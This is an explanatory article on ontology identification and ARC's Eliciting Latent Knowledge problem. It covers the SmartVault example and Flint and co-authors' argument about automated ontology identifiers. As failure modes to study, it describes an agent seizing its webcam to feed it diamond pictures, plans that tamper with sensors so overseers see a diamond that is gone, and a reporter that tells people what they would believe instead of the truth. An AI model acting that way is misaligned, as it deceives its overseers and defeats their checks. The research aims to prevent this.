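# Automated ontology identification: whether human concepts have a true boundary, and what safety guarantees depend on it

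## Background: finding human concepts inside an AI's model of the world

Ontology identification is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. An ontology here is the set of things and categories that a person or program uses to represent the world. A person might describe a scene in terms of diamonds, rooms and robbers, while a machine-learning system may accurately predict what a camera will show using internal categories that match none of these. Identifying the ontology means finding the part of the system's computation that corresponds to a given human concept, so that people can apply goals and questions stated in their own terms to the system's model.

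### The diamond maximizer

Alignment researchers often introduce the problem with the diamond maximizer, an imaginary program that would turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The task is to write this program, assuming it has unlimited computing power and no rivals, which removes most of the usual obstacles. The example uses diamond because defining it raises no ethical questions. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If nobody can specify even this goal, the complexity of human values cannot be the only difficulty.

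AIXI is the standard theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings and gives most weight to the simple ones that have predicted its sensory data. Its designers can interpret only each program's output, which is a forecast of the bits arriving from a sensor such as a webcam. The best program may well contain a model of every atom in the neighbourhood, but there is no general rule for working out from an arbitrary program how many diamonds are in the world it models. The designers could reward the agent for pictures of diamonds instead of actual diamonds, but then it would do best by seizing the webcam and feeding it pictures.

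A second attempt fixes the format of the model in advance. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms. Each atom in the model has a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to it. The agent can then measure diamond by counting the type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms. But the real universe runs on nuclear and quantum physics, which none of the permitted hypotheses describes directly. The simplest one that still fits the data is that an enormous computer built of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the diamond in the supposed universe outside that computer. It would ignore the carbon in front of it, because its goal is defined only in terms of classical carbon atoms, which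 the real world doesn't contain.

A person in the same position would say that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and carry on. The researchers who posed the problem had no candidate formula that would make a program do the same. Even the human response leaves some cases undecided. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons and weighs more, and a definition of diamond that predates neutrons doesn't settle whether a crystal of it counts. A realistic system would probably run into the difficulty long before a revolution in physics, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

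### SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), recast the difficulty as the problem of getting truthful answers out of a trained model. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and called this closely related to ontology identification. "Latent knowledge" means facts that a model's predictions depend on but do not show.

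The running example is SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes camera observations and a possible plan and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge the forecast videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos look good to them.

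Some of those plans only appear to protect the diamond. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is a reasonable precaution, but they choose not to rely on it. This is partly because sufficiently elaborate plans may defeat any set of sensors, and partly because they don't like people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

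Yet the predictor forecast the video correctly. If the camera will show a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the computation behind the forecast has to reflect the tampering somewhere. In this sense the predictor "knows" about it. Christiano and colleagues work from signs of knowledge rather than a formal definition, for example that some feature of the computation tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions by doing so. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer drawn from that computation, they would reject the plan without having to understand how the trick worked.

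A component called the reporter reads the predictor's internal computation and answers a question about a case, which is one possible situation together with its plan and sensor data. The obvious way to train the reporter is to use only cases that people can answer with confidence. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault, so that any tampering is easy to see. The hope is that a reporter that answers these cases correctly will also be right about cases that people cannot follow.

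To show how the hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables joined by probabilistic dependence. The predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The human has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match. Another, the human simulator, takes only the video and the plan from the predictor and computes what a person who saw them would conclude. After perfect tampering, the direct translator answers NO and the human simulator answers YES.

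Training on easy cases cannot separate the two reporters, because people answer those cases correctly and both reporters match the labels. Any mistake in the labels favours the simulator, which copies it. Christiano and colleagues also try richer data, such as labels from a person who operates the vault and knows which tricks he has played, but for each proposal they describe a bad reporter that would still pass. They also try penalising complexity, since looking up an answer should need less machinery than simulating a person. That works only while the predictor is small, because translating a vast model of atoms or fields into the number of people in a room could take more machinery than imitating the person who asks. None of their proposals works in the worst case, which is the standard they set.

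In one of the counterexamples, which is similar to the diamond maximizer problem, people adopt the Bayes net that predicts best. That net might contain no variable for "diamond", and then they could use it to label only the raw observations. Christiano and colleagues reserve the term "ontology identification" for this part of ELK, in which the learned model performs probabilistic inference and the main challenge is to find how it corresponds to the human model. They were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

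All this assumes that there is a correspondence to find. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explicitly assumes that both Bayes nets reflect some underlying reality and that some way of mapping between them exists. In a footnote to the earlier report, Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify precisely what the translating functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist". They can proceed anyway because their method needs only one case with an obvious right translation to refute a training strategy, but guaranteeing a reporter's answers would require much more.

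### Facts for the reporter, judgement for people

Christiano and colleagues ask a reporter for facts, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, but not for judgments about whether a plan is good. The reporter describes what a plan would bring about, and people use the values they already have to decide whether they want it, so designers don't have to write those values down. Christiano and colleagues list the complexity and incoherence of human values among the problems that ELK does not address.

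This division of labour is easy to picture for a vault but harder for a system whose actions will matter for centuries. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to extend it to such a system. A person uses the reporter to compare possible versions of himself a day from now. In one future the AI locks the door, in another it does not, and in one of the two he has missed a meal. He chooses which of these selves he would rather trust with the next decision. That self chooses a successor in the same way, and so on, until someone far down the line understands enough to judge the long-run consequences. The reporter therefore has to supply only mundane facts at each step. Small errors could accumulate along the chain, but Christiano and colleagues accept this as a risk that people already run whenever they choose how to live. Robert Miles, who works on alignment, has since challenged the division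 itself, arguing that people draw on their values when they extend a concept to a sufficiently novel situation.

### Which questions count

ARC says that ELK concerns straightforward "questions where the right answer is unambiguous and known by the model". Christiano and colleagues call this "narrow" elicitation. They require that the question already mean something to the person asking it, and that the right answer be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. Even a theft of the diamond by means that no human can follow would meet the second condition, because anyone who learned what had happened would agree that the diamond was gone.

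"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) draws a fairly clear line between central and border cases. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original commits a central example of robbery, but someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years does not. To defeat a training strategy, a critic must exhibit a central case where an answer is plainly wrong, and where the model understands the question and knows that the answer is wrong. Border cases do not count against a strategy, and the authors mostly want ELK research to ignore them.

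They still work through several, usually by asking why a thing looks the way it does rather than what it is. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether this is the chair he sat on a minute ago. The right answer is yes, because the human uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. Now suppose someone replaces the chair piece by piece during that minute. It may be ambiguous whether the result is the same chair, but it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

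Similarly, if an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, Christiano and colleagues expect a reporter to distinguish it from one picked from a strawberry plant when the assembly process is beyond human understanding. They don't expect the reporter to determine whether the assembled object is really a strawberry. If the plant is suspect too, one can ask where it came from, and continue back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual.

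The move has limits, as shown by the example of miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. An AI might model flu as a virus while its owner believes in miasma. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the authors would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that the owner attributes to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, the reporter should say that miasma was not the cause. But the authors would not accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the owner's concept is too poor to support unambiguous statements, and they regard how the reporter should behave here as a philosophical question.

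They give two reasons for staying with narrow questions. First, every strategy they know of already fails on plain cases. Second, narrow answers may be enough for safety. If the future is going well, it should be clear whether people are alive and healthy, so ambiguity about this means something has already gone wrong. This is a sensible reason to avoid ambiguous futures, but it doesn't settle how a reporter should respond to one, and a planner that searches for plans with the answer YES could find an ambiguous case where the reporter happens to give it. They rely on questions about causal history to guard against this, since a strange future should have a strange past. They support this with examples but present it as a hope.

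### The write-up

ARC invited questions about the report throughout December 2021, then held a contest with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that its known counterexamples did not defeat. The deadline was 15 February 2022. On 18 February, Alex Flint and co-authors posted a write-up on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers often publish early work, and presented it as a response to ARC's request for feedback on ontology identification. They suppose that somebody has found a solution and ask what else would then be possible, rather than proposing a training strategy. They were working towards a proof that no such solution exists, but say they did not reach one.

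Suppose a method learns from people's answers to easy factual questions, never wrongly answers YES, and correctly answers YES in at least one case beyond the easy ones. Could someone repeat it until it had settled how a human concept applies in every case? Extending a concept that far may depend on what people value. If it does, how could a finite set of answers about plain facts supply the knowledge needed?

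## The definition, and how repeating the procedure would answer every case

Flint and co-authors define an automated ontology identifier as a method with two guarantees. The safety guarantee rules out every wrong YES, and the generalization guarantee requires at least one YES beyond the cases that people have answered. They argue that the two guarantees together come close to a claim to answer every case, though neither looks like one alone.

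### Questions, cases and boundaries

Let Q be a question and C a set of cases. Q is objective over C if it has a YES or NO answer in every case in C. Q is written in ordinary language, since a person has to read and answer it to produce training data.

Flint and co-authors allow themselves to choose C and to reject vague questions, because they don't assume that every question is objective, or that an objective question has an answer in every conceivable situation. For example, it is unclear whether the diamond is in the vault if a plan grinds it to dust and leaves the dust there, or splits it and leaves both halves there. An identifier may therefore accept only questions of a certain form, such as "Is it 99% likely that X?" or "If the predictor is perfectly accurate in this case, does X hold?" The write-up doesn't specify further which questions qualify, and whether C may include ambiguous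 cases later became one of the main points of dispute.

Let T be the set of cases in C where the true answer is YES. A decision boundary B is the set of cases in C that get the answer YES. (A boundary is normally a line, but here it is simpler to use the word for everything on the line's YES side.) B is conservative if every case in B is also in T. The empty set is conservative for every question, because a reporter that always answers NO never wrongly answers YES.

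The easy set E is a set of cases that people answer perfectly when they see the sensor data and the plan. Engineers must also be able to draw samples from E and recognise whether a given case belongs to it. E need not contain every case that people could answer perfectly, and the full set would be hard to recognise. Engineers can get a conservative boundary from any easy set by asking a person about cases inside E and answering NO to everything else.

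B is helpful relative to E if it contains at least one case outside E. If B is also conservative, its answer in that case must be right, so B gives a correct YES that no person supplied.

Dropping either requirement would make the task trivial. Without helpfulness, a program could memorise the labelled cases and give no answer for anything else. It would never be wrong, but the owner of the vault would learn nothing new from it. Without conservativeness, random answers would pass, since one of them would eventually be a YES outside the easy set.

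The safety guarantee is strict because Christiano and colleagues judge proposals by their worst case. It rules out a wrong YES but permits a wrong NO, which suits a planner that acts only on YES. A wrong NO makes the planner reject a plan that would have worked, while a wrong YES may lose the owner his diamond. The guarantee protects him only if YES is the reassuring answer. If he asks "Has anyone tampered with the camera?", the dangerous mistake is a wrong NO, so he would have to ask instead whether the camera is free of tampering.

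### What the predictor has to contain

Each case has a plan π and sensor data in two parts, the observations X and the predictions Y. The predictor is a function that takes X and π and returns Y. In SmartVault, X is the video up to a certain time, Y is the video after that time, and π is a rule for moving the actuators in response to sensor readings. The question is "Is the diamond in the vault at the end?", and the easy set contains the cases in which the plan uses only one actuator.

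The write-up's other example is a predictor trained on human translations to translate Hungarian essays into English. The question is whether an essay is about astrology. X is the Hungarian text and Y is the translation. The plan is a set of notes that direct the reader to historical and linguistic resources. The easy set contains essays with a child's vocabulary. The hard part for people is recognising the topic, since an essay about astrology may never use the word. The hope is that a system trained only to translate will keep track of the topic somewhere in its computation, because doing so helps it translate.

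Flint and co-authors record the program trace Z for a reporter to read. Z contains the intermediate values that arise while the predictor runs, including X, Y and π. For a neural network, these values could be the activations of all its neurons, and for an ordinary program, the values of its variables after each statement. Flint and co-authors consider only deterministic predictors, which always produce the same trace from the same input.

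A predictor does useful computation for Q, relative to E, if some simple function of Z gives a boundary that is conservative and helpful relative to E. For example, the function might average neurons 137 and 199 of the SmartVault network and answer YES if they are active when the network produces its final output. To qualify, across the traces of all possible cases, it must never answer YES for a vault with no diamond in it and must answer YES for at least one plan that uses more than one actuator. For the essays, the function might answer YES whenever neuron 548 is active at some point in the translation.

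An automated ontology identifier is a procedure that takes a predictor Q, which does useful computation relative to E, and a finite set of cases from E with correct answers. It must return a reporter, which is a function of Z whose boundary is conservative and helpful relative to E.

The condition on the predictor makes the identifier's task easier. Without it, a predictor could in principle be a table that lists a forecast for every input, with no intermediate steps for a reporter to read, and it would be unfair to fault an identifier for finding nothing there. One of the co-authors explained in the forum discussion that they wanted the requirements to be as easy as possible to meet because they were working towards an impossibility result. But the condition also means that whoever trains the predictor must make it compute something close to what the reporter will need, as well as forecast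 well, and nobody knows how to train for that or how to check it. The condition also guarantees only that a good function exists, not that the labels are enough to pick it out from the bad ones.

Flint and co-authors leave "simple" undefined, calling it a free parameter, and say that their argument works without a definition. They describe two extremes. If any computable function counts as simple, suitable predictors are plausible, but it is hard to believe that an identifier could find the right function among so many. If a simple function must fit within a circuit of fixed size, whatever the question or dataset, an identifier could plausibly search them all, but it is hard to believe that engineers would find predictors whose traces need so little further processing.

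A strict limit could also let in the wrong functions. A commenter pointed out that it could exclude the direct translator if the predictor is very large. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a related counterexample to the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, which was proposed because a human simulator uses only what a person would see. A bad reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers and pick some possible world consistent with the observations. Where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating directly, this trick is also simpler and faster.

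So a limit tight enough to exclude the direct translator may still admit the human simulator, which is not conservative because perfect tampering makes it wrongly answer YES. This does not quite defeat the definition, because a predictor does useful computation if some simple function gets just one new case right without ever wrongly answering YES. That is far less than a direct translator does. For example, a test that recognises the diamond in one unusual position would be enough.

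### Repeating the procedure

Suppose an identifier exists and the engineers begin with an easy set E₀. Its conservative boundary B₀ contains the cases in E₀ where people answer YES. The engineers train a predictor that does useful computation relative to E₀, and give it to the identifier with a finite sample of labelled cases. The identifier returns a reporter whose conservative boundary B₁ contains at least one case outside E₀.

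The engineers then take the union of the old and new boundaries, B₀ and B₁. Both lie inside T, so their union does too and is also conservative. The new YES cases are certain to be labelled correctly, so the engineers can use them as further training data. They add everything in B₁ to E₀ to form a larger easy set, E₁. They can still recognise its members, because they can run the reporter on any case and see whether it answers YES. They then train another predictor that does useful computation relative to E₁, and repeat the procedure.

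The result is a growing collection of predictors, each with its own reporter. The collection outputs YES if any of its reporters does. Each reporter has to be simple, but together they can capture a concept too complex for any single simple test. People label only the initial cases, and reporters label the rest. From then on, "easy" means only that a person or a reporter has supplied a correct answer, whether or not a person could have.

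Each round needs a new predictor with something new in its trace. Flint and co-authors suggest recording more kinds of sensor data, trying different network designs and dividing the data in different ways. Splitting a video into earlier and later frames is necessary only for a predictor that will help choose plans. Other predictors could forecast the bottom half of each frame from the top half, or reconstruct the plan from the finished video. The authors expect predictors trained on such different tasks to learn different things about the world.

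They admit that they have no theory of when a prediction task produces useful computation. A model of a given size, or a given computing budget, might reach a limit, but they would be surprised by a fundamental limit, where cases remained and no prediction task of any kind could make even one more answerable. They call this a "knowledge closure" point, and several critics of the argument think we should expect something like it.

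A fixed point of the process is a boundary that another round would leave unchanged. Suppose that for every easy set E that contains E₀, except C itself, the engineers can find a predictor that does useful computation relative to E. The central claim is that any fixed point then answers every case in C correctly.

If the engineers have a predictor that does useful computation, the identifier returns a helpful reporter and the boundary grows. So the boundary can stop growing only if they can't find such a predictor. By assumption, this can happen only if E doesn't contain E₀ or E is all of C. The process starts from E₀ and never removes anything, so E always contains E₀. When the boundary stops growing, E must therefore be all of C, and every case has a correct answer.

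### A ten-case example

A small example shows that the exception in this claim is wrong. Let C contain ten cases. The true answer is YES in cases 1 to 6 and NO in cases 7 to 10. People can answer cases 1, 2, 7 and 8, so these are the initial easy set. One possible run is this:

| Round | New YES answers | All YES answers so far | Easy set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2 (from people) | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
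| 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 |

After round 3, cases 9 and 10 are still outside the easy set. A helpful boundary would have to classify at least one of them as YES, which would be wrong. No boundary can be both helpful and conservative, so no predictor can do useful computation relative to this easy set. The process stops with eight of the ten cases in the easy set.

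Cases 9 and 10 could never have entered the easy set, because each round adds only YES cases. The reporter may wrongly answer NO, so its NO answers are unsafe as training data. The claim assumes that a suitable predictor is available for every easy set smaller than C, but none can exist for the set {1, …, 8}. The same problem arises for any question with a case outside the initial easy set whose true answer is NO, and any realistic question would have such a case. For such questions, the claim is literally true only because its assumption is never met.

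The repair is to change the exception and require a suitable predictor for every easy set that still lacks some member of T, instead of for every easy set short of C. The process can then stop only when the easy set contains all of T. At every stage, the cases the collection answers YES to are exactly the members of T in the current easy set, because people supplied the first ones correctly and each round adds the same cases to both groups. So when the process stops, the collection answers YES to everything in T and NO to everything else. In the example, it correctly answers NO to cases 9 and 10, and the original conclusion holds.

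The engineers would not know that they had finished, though. They would know only that they had failed to find another useful predictor, which could also happen if a case whose true answer is YES remained and they had not been ingenious enough to reach it. To confirm the NO answers, they could run the process again on the opposite question, "Is the diamond absent from the vault?", for which cases 7 to 10 are the YES cases. If the identifier works for that question too, cases 9 and 10 enter the easy set, which then equals C. Its working for both questions is an additional assumption, since an identifier that can safely recognise diamonds in vaults might not recognise every way a diamond can be missing.

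### Whether the process ever arrives

The claim describes what a fixed point would be like if the process reached one. Flint and co-authors say they have not shown that the process reaches one, and that they would need to assume much more about the boundaries to show it.

With finitely many cases, the process always finishes, because each round settles at least one more member of T. The ten-case example takes at most four rounds, but larger examples could take impractically long. A commenter imagined a vault with 500 actuators, each either on or off, where half of the 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations are safe. At one new case per round, the process would need about 2⁴⁹⁹ rounds, far more than the roughly 2³⁹⁹ operations that the commenter estimated the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. A co-author accepted this but replied that if the scheme existed, extrapolation far beyond what seems reasonable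 would still be possible in principle. That is a fair answer, because the argument is about what an identifier could infer from a limited set of labels, and nobody proposes to run the process.

With infinitely many cases the trouble is more serious, as another commenter showed with the Hungarian essays. In this example, the easy set contains simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. A very modest method of improvement removes a blank space from the end of an essay, if there is one, and classifies what is left. Blank space at the end of an essay doesn't change its topic, so the method never introduces a wrong YES. The method is also helpful, because adding enough spaces to the end of an easy essay about astrology makes it too long for the easy set.

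The next round handles essays with one more surplus space, and the round after that handles essays with two more. Every round solves new cases, and the rounds never end, but together they achieve no more than a program that trims the spaces from the end of an essay and then runs the original classifier. Trimming doesn't change a long essay about astrology that ends with a full stop, so that essay would never get the correct answer, YES.

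This does not contradict the claim, since the process never reaches a fixed point, but it shows that endless improvement is compatible with learning almost nothing. Under the assumption about predictors, further improvement would be possible once the easy set contained all the padded essays. No finite number of rounds produces that set, so the engineers can never apply the assumption to it. A mathematician could treat the limit of the infinite sequence as a new starting point and continue through further limits. That longer process must eventually end, because every step uses up at least one case. But the engineers could begin the second sequence only if they had a finite rule that summed up the first. Trimming spaces is such a rule, but one is not guaranteed to exist for every sequence.

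A co-author agreed with the objection and suggested a stronger guarantee, that each round must settle a fixed percentage of the remaining cases. The percentage would be calculated with a measure, which assigns a size to any collection of cases. Given the ten-case example, "remaining cases" should mean the truly YES cases outside the easy set, since a conservative reporter can add no others. If each round settles at least 10% of them, at most 0.9ⁿ of the original amount is left after n rounds, which is under 1% after 44 rounds. Padding essays with blank spaces would no longer qualify unless the measure gave those spaces great weight.

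Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, proved a convergence theorem for a similar process. In co-training, two learners train on different parts of each example and label examples for each other. With web pages, one learner might use the text of a page and the other the text of links to it. From a few labelled pages, the link learner may learn that a page linked to as "my advisor" is probably a professor's home page. The text learner then trains on the pages found this way and can recognise other professors' pages even when the links to them are uninformative.

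Balcan and colleagues assume that neither learner is ever "confident but wrong". Each either correctly identifies an example as positive or gives no opinion, as a conservative reporter does if its NO is read as "don't know". They also assume that the positive examples have a property called expansion. For any two sets of examples on which the learners might be confident, the share of positive examples on which exactly one learner is confident must be at least ε times the share on which both are or the share on which neither is, whichever is smaller. One learner then always has a substantial number of examples to pass to the other. If ρ is the share that the learners cover at the start and e is the acceptable final error, the process needs on the order of (1/ε) log(1/e) + 1/(ερ) rounds to succeed with high probability.

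Only the positive examples have to expand, just as the process has to reach only the members of T in the ten-case example. Balcan and colleagues find this natural for classifying documents by topic, because documents on a certain topic have something in common and all other documents may not. Learners that are confident about both positive and negative examples also exist, but for fewer kinds of concept.

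In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, a concept's positive cases fill a rectangle, and the learner returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples it has seen. This learner never wrongly answers YES, but retraining it on its own YES answers produces a rectangle no larger than before. The growth in their theorem comes from the second view of the data, which must not be too closely correlated with the first. Flint and co-authors look to the same source for progress when they call for new sensors and new prediction tasks. But Balcan and colleagues state how much the second view must add, and they know in advance that the concept belongs to a class their learners can handle. Nobody has shown that "diamond" meets conditions like these across all the situations a powerful planner might consider.

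A percentage guarantee would also make the argument depend on the choice of measure. If the measure weights situations by how often they arise in ordinary life, a case in which unfamiliar physics alters the diamond may have almost no weight. The process could then settle 99.9% of the remaining cases without settling any that would force people to rethink their concept, and those are the cases that make its supposed power seem strange. A measure that gave such cases substantial weight would make that power seem strange again, but the guarantee would then be much harder to believe.

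### How much the premise assumes

Even if convergence were settled, the claim would still depend on the assumption that engineers can always find another useful predictor. A commenter observed that this assumption becomes stronger as C grows, because it covers every easy set between E₀ and C. In the ten-case example, a round could start with any easy set made up of the original four cases and at most three of cases 3 to 6. There are 15 such sets, including the original one. If there were one more truly YES case to reach, there would be 31, and each further case would roughly double the number. A single run visits only a few of these sets, but the assumption has to cover them all because nobody knows in advance which ones the run will visit.

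What the larger sets require matters more than the number. One easy set contains every case in the example except 6, 9 and 10. A helpful boundary must include one of those three, and a conservative one can include only case 6. So the assumption already implies that some predictor has a simple function of its trace that answers YES to case 6 and is never wrong when it answers YES. The same reasoning works for any truly YES case that people did not label. If the easy set contains all the other YES cases, a boundary can be both helpful and conservative only if it includes the one left out.

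The premise requires "at least one more case" for every possible easy set, so it already says, before any repetition, that every truly YES case outside the original easy set has a safe and simple test that recognises it. This may be believable if C contains only variations on familiar robberies. But if C includes situations in which it is hard to say what the question means, there was good reason to doubt the premise from the start, and a strange conclusion is not surprising. The commenter who raised the point thought that the write-up began with the narrow kind of C and later drew conclusions about the wide kind.

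Repetition adds a way to find the tests using only correct labels and the identifier's guarantee. Flint and co-authors do not require an identifier to work for all possible easy sets, because some are too trivial for anyone to plausibly generalize from. They suppose only that it works for some easy set that real people can answer perfectly. This leaves another gap, because repeating the procedure requires the identifier to work again for each enlarged set until the procedure ends.

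Another commenter asked why a reporter couldn't answer the easy questions and a small subset of the hard ones without anybody being able to repeat the process indefinitely. A co-author replied that one would have to deny that the question has a true boundary, that the method generalizes or that it remains conservative, and that each denial also rules out automated ontology identification under the paper's definition. Denying generalization, the co-author said, means that for some easy set no prediction task can ever yield one more case. That may be true of a very large easy set but not of the original one. An identifier could then extend the original human labels several times and stop, having met its guarantee for the easy set its users cared about. The proof does not exclude this, because it does not show that a method capable of the first extension must also be capable of all the later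 ones.

### What the authors claim to have shown

The argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which starts from an assumption and shows that it leads to an unacceptable result. Here, that result is a reporter that answers every case using only a limited set of plain factual answers. When a critic in the discussion objected to the iteration, a co-author replied that the whole point was that it made no sense.

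Flint and co-authors say that this result seemed counter-intuitive to them but that they found no formal inconsistency, so they have no proof of impossibility. They describe their argument for the dilemma between extrapolating forever and knowing when to stop as semi-formal, and their argument that neither option is reasonable as informal. They add that either argument could easily be mistaken.

Flint and co-authors considered one route to a real contradiction. In David Wolpert's mathematical model, observers are part of the deterministic universe they observe, and he proves that no device in it can infer the opposite of its own output. If the finished reporter could answer every question, one could ask it whether it was about to answer NO. Flint and co-authors thought that they could set up this contradiction, but that it would only show that no reporter can answer self-referential questions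 of this sort, leaving open whether one could answer questions about diamonds.

They also list several things that would remain possible even if someone proved their suspicion correct. One is ordinary statistical learning, since it gives no absolute guarantee against a wrong YES. Another is artificial general intelligence, including systems that understand the world, pursue goals and talk to people in natural language. People could also still find their own concepts inside a trained model by studying it piece by piece until they understood it, and revising their concepts as they learned. A proof would rule out only a mechanical method that uses finitely many answers about cases people understand to extend a human word, with a guarantee, to cases they do not.

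Their last example is a human mind running on a computer. This person could examine a machine-learning model, work out what it represented and answer YES or NO when asked whether the diamond was still in the vault, even if the answer depended on entirely new physics. Flint and co-authors see no conflict between this and the impossibility they suspect, because the uploaded person would use his own values to decide how the word "diamond" should apply. Other people could trust his answer to the extent that they shared those values.

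## Whether a concept must have a right answer in every case

An uploaded person might have to consult his values before he can say whether "diamond" applies to some new kind of matter. If so, perhaps there was no right answer until he gave one. But a guarantee against wrong answers seems to require that right answers exist. In the forum discussion, Flint and co-authors disagreed with their critics about how many right answers a concept must have before such a guarantee makes sense.

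### The choice put to critics

One commenter attributed the surprising power of the repeated procedure to its assumptions. A co-author replied that one could deny that a true boundary exists, that the method generalizes, or that it is conservative. The last two are part of the definition of automated ontology identification, so denying either means giving up on it. Denying the true boundary, the co-author said, means saying there is no fact of the matter about the question, and in that case there would be nothing for a safety guarantee to guarantee.

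The commenter objected that the assumption of a true boundary was "the whole ball game". It implies that people's intuitions about diamonds already label every case, including cases nobody has considered. The commenter saw no reason why the true function had to be total, meaning that it answers YES or NO in every case. A partial function would leave some cases unanswered, and the commenter's example was a diamond taken apart molecule by molecule and then put back together.

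The co-author's account of what it means to deny the boundary treats two different claims as one. A person can hold that a question has no answer in some cases but does have one in most. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), for example, the philosopher Kit Fine stipulates that a whole number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. The rule doesn't cover 13, 14 or 15, so "Is n nice?" has no complete boundary. But a program that answers YES only to numbers above 15 is still conservative in a clear sense, because it never calls a number nice unless the rule makes it so. If people have labelled only the numbers up to 20, its YES to 21 is also helpful. Both guarantees can therefore hold for a concept with gaps.

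A partial labelling does not by itself stop the engineers from repeating the procedure. If we define T as the set of cases where the concept settles the answer as YES, the earlier argument still applies. With the repaired assumption about predictors, the process still stops only when it has found all of T.

Suppose case 6 in the ten-case example is ambiguous, meaning that the concept gives no answer there. The process now stops after finding cases 1 to 5. If the identifier also works for the opposite question, a second run finds cases 7 to 10, and neither run gives case 6 a YES. The engineers end up with exactly the answers that the concept contains. This is less astonishing than a machine that completes the concept for every conceivable situation, though the machine would still have to find where the clear cases end.

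### Which cases belong to C

Flint and co-authors can allow for gaps by leaving ambiguous cases out of C. Every case in C then has a label by definition, and the write-up makes no claim about cases outside it. Restricting C and using a partial labelling could be two ways of describing the same concept.

The two descriptions do not protect the owner of the vault equally well. A conservative boundary is a set of cases in C, so a YES outside C does not count as a mistake. But nothing restricts a planner to C, and it may find a plan that grinds the diamond to dust while the chosen neurons happen to be active. To protect the owner, the guarantee must cover every case the planner can propose and forbid YES wherever YES is not the true answer, including where there is no answer. This guarantee is stronger than the one in the write-up, and engineers can state it only if they drop the assumption that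 every case has an answer.

According to the commenter who thought that C grows during the write-up, this happens when Flint and co-authors turn to the implications. There they treat the finished reporter as able to answer in a much larger set of cases, where the meaning of the question depends on unstated facts about the world and about what people want. For example, a plan might make it unclear what counts as "the vault". An identifier would then have to infer that the owner really wants to know whether he will be able to spend his diamond, and answer that question instead of the one he asked. The commenter agreed that an identifier shouldn't be able to do this, but thought that such cases should never have been in C.

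The write-up's claim about fixed points concerns the cases in C, but its discussion of implications extends to "deeply unfamiliar situations", in which the identifier would in effect be judging whether an extension of the concept was good enough for people's purposes. The conclusion extends further, to extrapolating "to the limit of cases that can be considered". The proof contains no step from C to this wider set.

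Flint and co-authors anticipate a proposal to confine the identifier to familiar cases. They reply that if the identifier would also be safe beyond those cases, its safety would still need explaining. That is true, but their definition requires safety only over C, so a method could satisfy it and still fail on the first case outside C.

A better reply is that an unfamiliar case need not be ambiguous, as with a theft that no human can follow. Another commenter thought there were a great many cases in which it is clear what it would mean for the diamond to be there but no person could supply the label, and took these to be the main concern of ELK. It would be remarkable if a reporter could learn to answer all of them correctly from a few easy labels.

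A reporter that answers correctly in strange cases has not necessarily learned anything about human values. If the question already has an answer in such a case, the reporter may be able to get it right by keeping track of the facts. If people would first have to choose how to extend the word, there is no answer yet, and the case lies outside C. To create a puzzle about values, Flint and co-authors need cases where something people value has already settled the answer. Some questions may be like this. If "my diamond" means whatever the owner could sell as his diamond, then what buyers value already helps to determine what the concept applies to. Whether values also help settle plain factual questions in this way depends on how and why people revise their concepts.

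### Three readings of "the same diamond"

Suppose the owner asks, "Is the same diamond in the vault?" Four plans each leave every atom of the stone in the vault. The first moves the stone to another shelf, the second cuts it in half, and the third grinds it to dust. The fourth takes it apart atom by atom and then puts each one back where it was.

"The same diamond" has several possible precise meanings. On a matter reading, the answer is YES if all the original atoms are in the vault, however they are arranged. On a history reading, it is YES if a piece at least a third the size of the original has held together the whole time. On a form reading, it is YES if the original atoms make up a single crystal of the original shape at the end, whatever happened in between.

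| What the plan does to the stone | Matter | History | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves it | YES | YES | YES |
| Cuts it in half | YES | YES | NO |
| Grinds it to dust | YES | NO | NO |
| Takes it apart and reassembles it | YES | NO | YES |

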